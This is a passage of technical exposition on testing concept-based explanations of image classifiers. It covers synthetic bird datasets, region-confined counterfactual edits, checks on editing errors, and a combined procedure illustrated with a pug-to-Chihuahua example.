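*FunnyBirds* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2023) introduces a dataset of computer-drawn birds for testing these methods where the right answer is known. The birds are assembled from 4 types of beak, 6 of wings, 4 of feet, 3 of eyes and 9 of tail, which allows 2,592 combinations. Fifty of these, chosen at random, are the dataset's species. The 50,000 training images and 500 test images vary in viewpoint, lighting and background objects.

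Because a program draws the birds, it can redraw the same scene without the beak. Nothing else changes, as it might with an image editor, so the drop in the classifier's score is the effect of the beak. Removing a beak from a photograph would normally produce a picture unlike any in the training data, and the score might drop for that reason alone. Hesse and colleagues avoid this by including birds with missing parts in the training set. If a bird's remaining parts fit three species, the correct answer gives all three equal probability.

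Hesse and colleagues acknowledge that removing one part at a time gives each part's true importance only if the parts act separately, which they may not in a real network. The 50 species share 54 possible combinations of tail and wings, so if the species were drawn at random, roughly 40 per cent would have a combination that no other species has. A classifier could identify these species without the beak, feet or eyes. If either the tail or the wings alone were also enough to identify such a species, the classifier could lose one of them without changing its answer. Each would then seem unimportant, although removing both would leave the classifier guessing.

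The birds could also be used to test concept curves. Someone could draw sequences in which the beak and tail change together from one species to another, and plot a curve for each part. Changing each part alone would then show how often the part with the steeper curve also has the larger effect. Drawn birds have much simpler shapes than dogs, so success would be encouraging but not conclusive.

### Edits confined to one part

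Photographs have no removable parts, but one can restrict an edit to a region. Vandenhende, Mahajan and colleagues (2022), in *Making Heads or Tails*, exchange regions between two photographs, with no generator involved. In the running example, these would be a pug and a Chihuahua. A late layer of the classifier describes each photograph as a grid of 7 by 7 cells, each a list of activations. The method replaces cells of the pug's grid with cells from the Chihuahua's:

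new cell i = (1 − a(i)) · (pug's cell i) + a(i) · (chosen Chihuahua cell)

The number a(i) is 1 for a cell that changes and 0 for the rest. At each step, the software picks the exchange that most increases

log(probability of Chihuahua) + 0.4 · log(match)

and it continues until the answer switches. The match is high when the two cells show the same part of the body, as judged by a separate network that learned without labels. Without this term, an earlier method could replace a bird's wing with another bird's head. Vandenhende and colleagues report that their exchanges were 27 per cent more consistent in this respect, across two collections of bird photographs and one of dogs.

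If exchanging the ear cells changes the classifier's answer, something about the ears matters, but the result can't show whether it is their size, colour or outline because the exchange replaces everything in the cells. The cells also overlap in what they describe, because a late layer combines information from a wide area of the photograph. The classifier could also be responding to a combination of activations that no real picture would produce. To narrow down which property matters, Vandenhende and colleagues add a vocabulary of attributes. For two species of kingfisher, this singled out the colour of the beak.

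Other methods do produce a picture. Sobieski, Grzywaczewski and Sadlej (2024), in *Rethinking Visual Counterfactual Explanations Through Region Constraint*, object that earlier counterfactuals spread their changes over the whole image. Their method replaces the content of a region chosen in advance, which a user can draw by hand, using the classifier to guide the replacement. *CoLa-DCE* (2024) uses concepts to guide a diffusion model that generates counterfactuals.

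An edit confined to the ears can still change something other than their size, however. If the classifier guides the edit, the software will paint whatever raises the Chihuahua score inside the outline of the ears, which might be a patch of pale fur. In *FiRe*, a mask confined an edit of a person's smile to the area around the mouth, but it couldn't prevent changes there from being too strong. To test ear size, someone has to specify the size and make the edit without the classifier's guidance.

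### Checking that the edit did what it should

Image editors don't always make the requested change. When Penzel and Denzler asked for a darker background and unchanged fur, the editor sometimes changed the animal and left the background nearly as it was, and once it replaced the animal. They switched to a simple program that darkens or brightens pixels more strongly towards the edges of the picture. Even then, the unbiased classifier labelled some of the edited dogs as cats, and Penzel and Denzler suspect that the program had altered the animals too.

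A mask can catch the worst editing errors. *Uncovering Faithfulness Gaps in VLMs via Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing* (2026), which tests vision-language models with edited photographs, outlines the object named in the editing instruction and compares the original and edited pictures pixel by pixel. An edit passes only if the picture changes enough inside the outline and little outside it. The outline comes from the edited picture if the editor adds the object, and from the original if the editor removes or modifies it.

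For larger ears, the mask should cover the ears in both pictures, because the new ears extend over what used to be background. An edit could still pass while making the ears paler as well as larger, because all the change would lie inside the mask. The five measurements of the ear, and those of the other eight parts, would reveal this.

Removing a concept is harder to verify than adding one. In *A Framework for Evaluating Zero-Shot Image Generation in Concept-based Explainability*, Astolfi, Bianchi and colleagues (2026) asked an image model to remove 41 concepts from photographs of related classes. For golf balls, these concepts included grass, plastic and the spherical shape. They then measured how much the concept's importance, as scored by a method related to TCAV, and the probability of the class fell for several classifiers. The two drops had a rank correlation of 0.656, which they take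 as a sign that the removal worked.

The correlation is reassuring, but damage to the picture could also produce it. If the model turns the golf ball into a grey smear while removing its roundness, both the importance of roundness and the probability of "golf ball" fall. Some concepts also can't be removed without removing the object. For example, a honeycomb without the honeycombed pattern is no longer a honeycomb. The correlation would be stronger evidence if other concepts had kept their importance after the edit.

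A direct check uses a detector that is independent of the classifier, which should no longer find the removed concept but should find every other concept as before. Astolfi and colleagues' results suggest building this detector from real photographs, because concept directions computed from generated pictures had an average cosine similarity of only 0.54 to 0.59 with those from real ones. Their importance scores also changed less when the concept was removed.

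If a small unwanted change remains, one can estimate its effect and subtract it. Suppose an edit that enlarges the ears also brightens the coat by 4 units of luminance, and g rises by 1.5. A separate edit that brightens only the coat by 20 units raises g by 2. If g rises linearly with brightness, the 4 units account for 0.4, which leaves 1.1 for the ears. This correction assumes that the two effects add up, so it is reasonable only when the unwanted change is small.

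### When the edited picture looks unnatural

If a pug is edited to have a Chihuahua's ears, the classifier's scores may change because the combination is unusual or because the editor left faint traces, rather than because of the ears themselves. Retraining the classifier on such images, as Hesse and colleagues did with their birds, would solve this problem for a new classifier, but it would not show how an existing ResNet-50 works.

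Three comparisons would help. Running the pug image through the editor with no change requested shows the effect of the editing itself. Shrinking the ears by the same amount should move g the other way if size matters, but if g moves because the altered ears look odd, it would probably move the same way in both cases. An equally large edit to something irrelevant, such as widening a patch of grass, shows how easily any edit of that size changes the scores.

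Photographing real objects avoids the problem, because no editor is involved and the object itself stays the same. Penzel and Denzler photographed a toy elephant, giraffe and stegosaurus as they turned on a turntable. CLIP, the model they tested, matched the pictures with the correct name best when the animal stood sideways, and worst when it faced towards or away from the camera. Many dogs raise and flatten their ears, so photographs of one dog taken a few seconds apart could test the effect of ear position, but not of ear size.

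Goyal and colleagues note that their definition assumes one concept can change while all the others stay the same, and that this may fail when concepts exclude each other. A better editor would not remove this limit. Larger ears have to cover something, so either the background or the visible part of the head must shrink. Researchers therefore have to choose what to hold constant. One might keep the head's visible area constant and another the dog's total area, and they would measure slightly different effects.

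### Concepts that act only together

Changing one concept at a time can miss concepts that matter in combination. Lang and colleagues found a mild example in a classifier of plant leaves. For one sick leaf, changing any one of three attributes had little effect on the probability, but changing all three switched the classification to healthy. Each change alone moved the logit noticeably, so the softmax function accounted for much of the apparent interaction, which is another reason to measure g.

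True interaction would remain visible in g. To find it, one needs four versions of the same dog: the original, one with larger ears, one with a paler coat, and one with both. The interaction is

g(both) − g(ears only) − g(coat only) + g(original)

If g is −6 for the original, −5 with larger ears, −4 with a paler coat and −3 with both, the effects add together and the interaction is zero. If g is −6 for the first three versions and 1 for the last, the interaction is 7, because the changes have no effect on g separately but together raise it by 7, which switches the classifier's answer.

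Testing every pair quickly requires many tests, since the 45 measurements of a dog form 990 pairs, while six candidates form only 15. Lang and colleagues reduce the number of tests by adding the attribute with the largest further effect at each step. This method finds combinations whose members each help a little, but it can miss the extreme case above, where neither change has any effect until the other is present.

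### From concept curves to single-concept edits

Concept curves and single-concept edits complement each other. A curve gives a concept to change and an amount to change it by. Making that edit then shows whether the classifier responds to the concept, which the curve can't show.

1. Generate sequences for many pugs and plot the curves. For each concept, record the change between the first frame and the boundary in its original units.
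2. Choose perhaps six candidates. Most should be concepts that changed a great deal before the boundary, but at least one should have stayed flat, and one should be the background.
3. Starting from the first frame, change one candidate by the amount recorded in step 1, in several small steps. Check each picture with the masks and measurements, and discard edits that altered other parts noticeably.
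4. Record g at every step, and note whether the answer switches. Do the same for the unedited, reversed and irrelevant edits.
5. Starting from a frame just past the boundary, return one candidate to its original value and see how far g falls.
6. Test pairs of the remaining candidates, then repeat the whole procedure with other dogs and retrained classifiers.

Step 2 includes a flat concept because a search can leave a concept unchanged even when the classifier depends on it. Combining the two kinds of evidence gives four possible results for each concept.

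| Concept curve before the boundary | Effect of the single edit on g | Most likely reading |
|---|---|---|
| Changes | Clear | The concept contributed to the switch |
| Changes | None | The concept accompanied the switch, or acts only in combination |
| Flat | Clear | The classifier uses the concept, but this sequence did not |
| Flat | None | Nothing suggests that the concept matters for this dog |

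In an invented example, g rises from −6 at the start of the sequence to 0 at the boundary, while the ears grow from 600 to 950 pixels. Enlarging only the ears to 950 pixels in the first frame raises g by 1.5, and the irrelevant edits change it by no more than 0.1. Shrinking the ears back to 600 pixels in the boundary frame lowers g by 1.4. The ears then account for about a quarter of the rise in g, and other changes account for the rest. If enlarging the ears had raised g by only 0.2, but shrinking them at the boundary had lowered it by 2, ear size would matter mainly once the rest of the dog already looked like a Chihuahua. The next step would be to edit the ears together with the coat or the snout.
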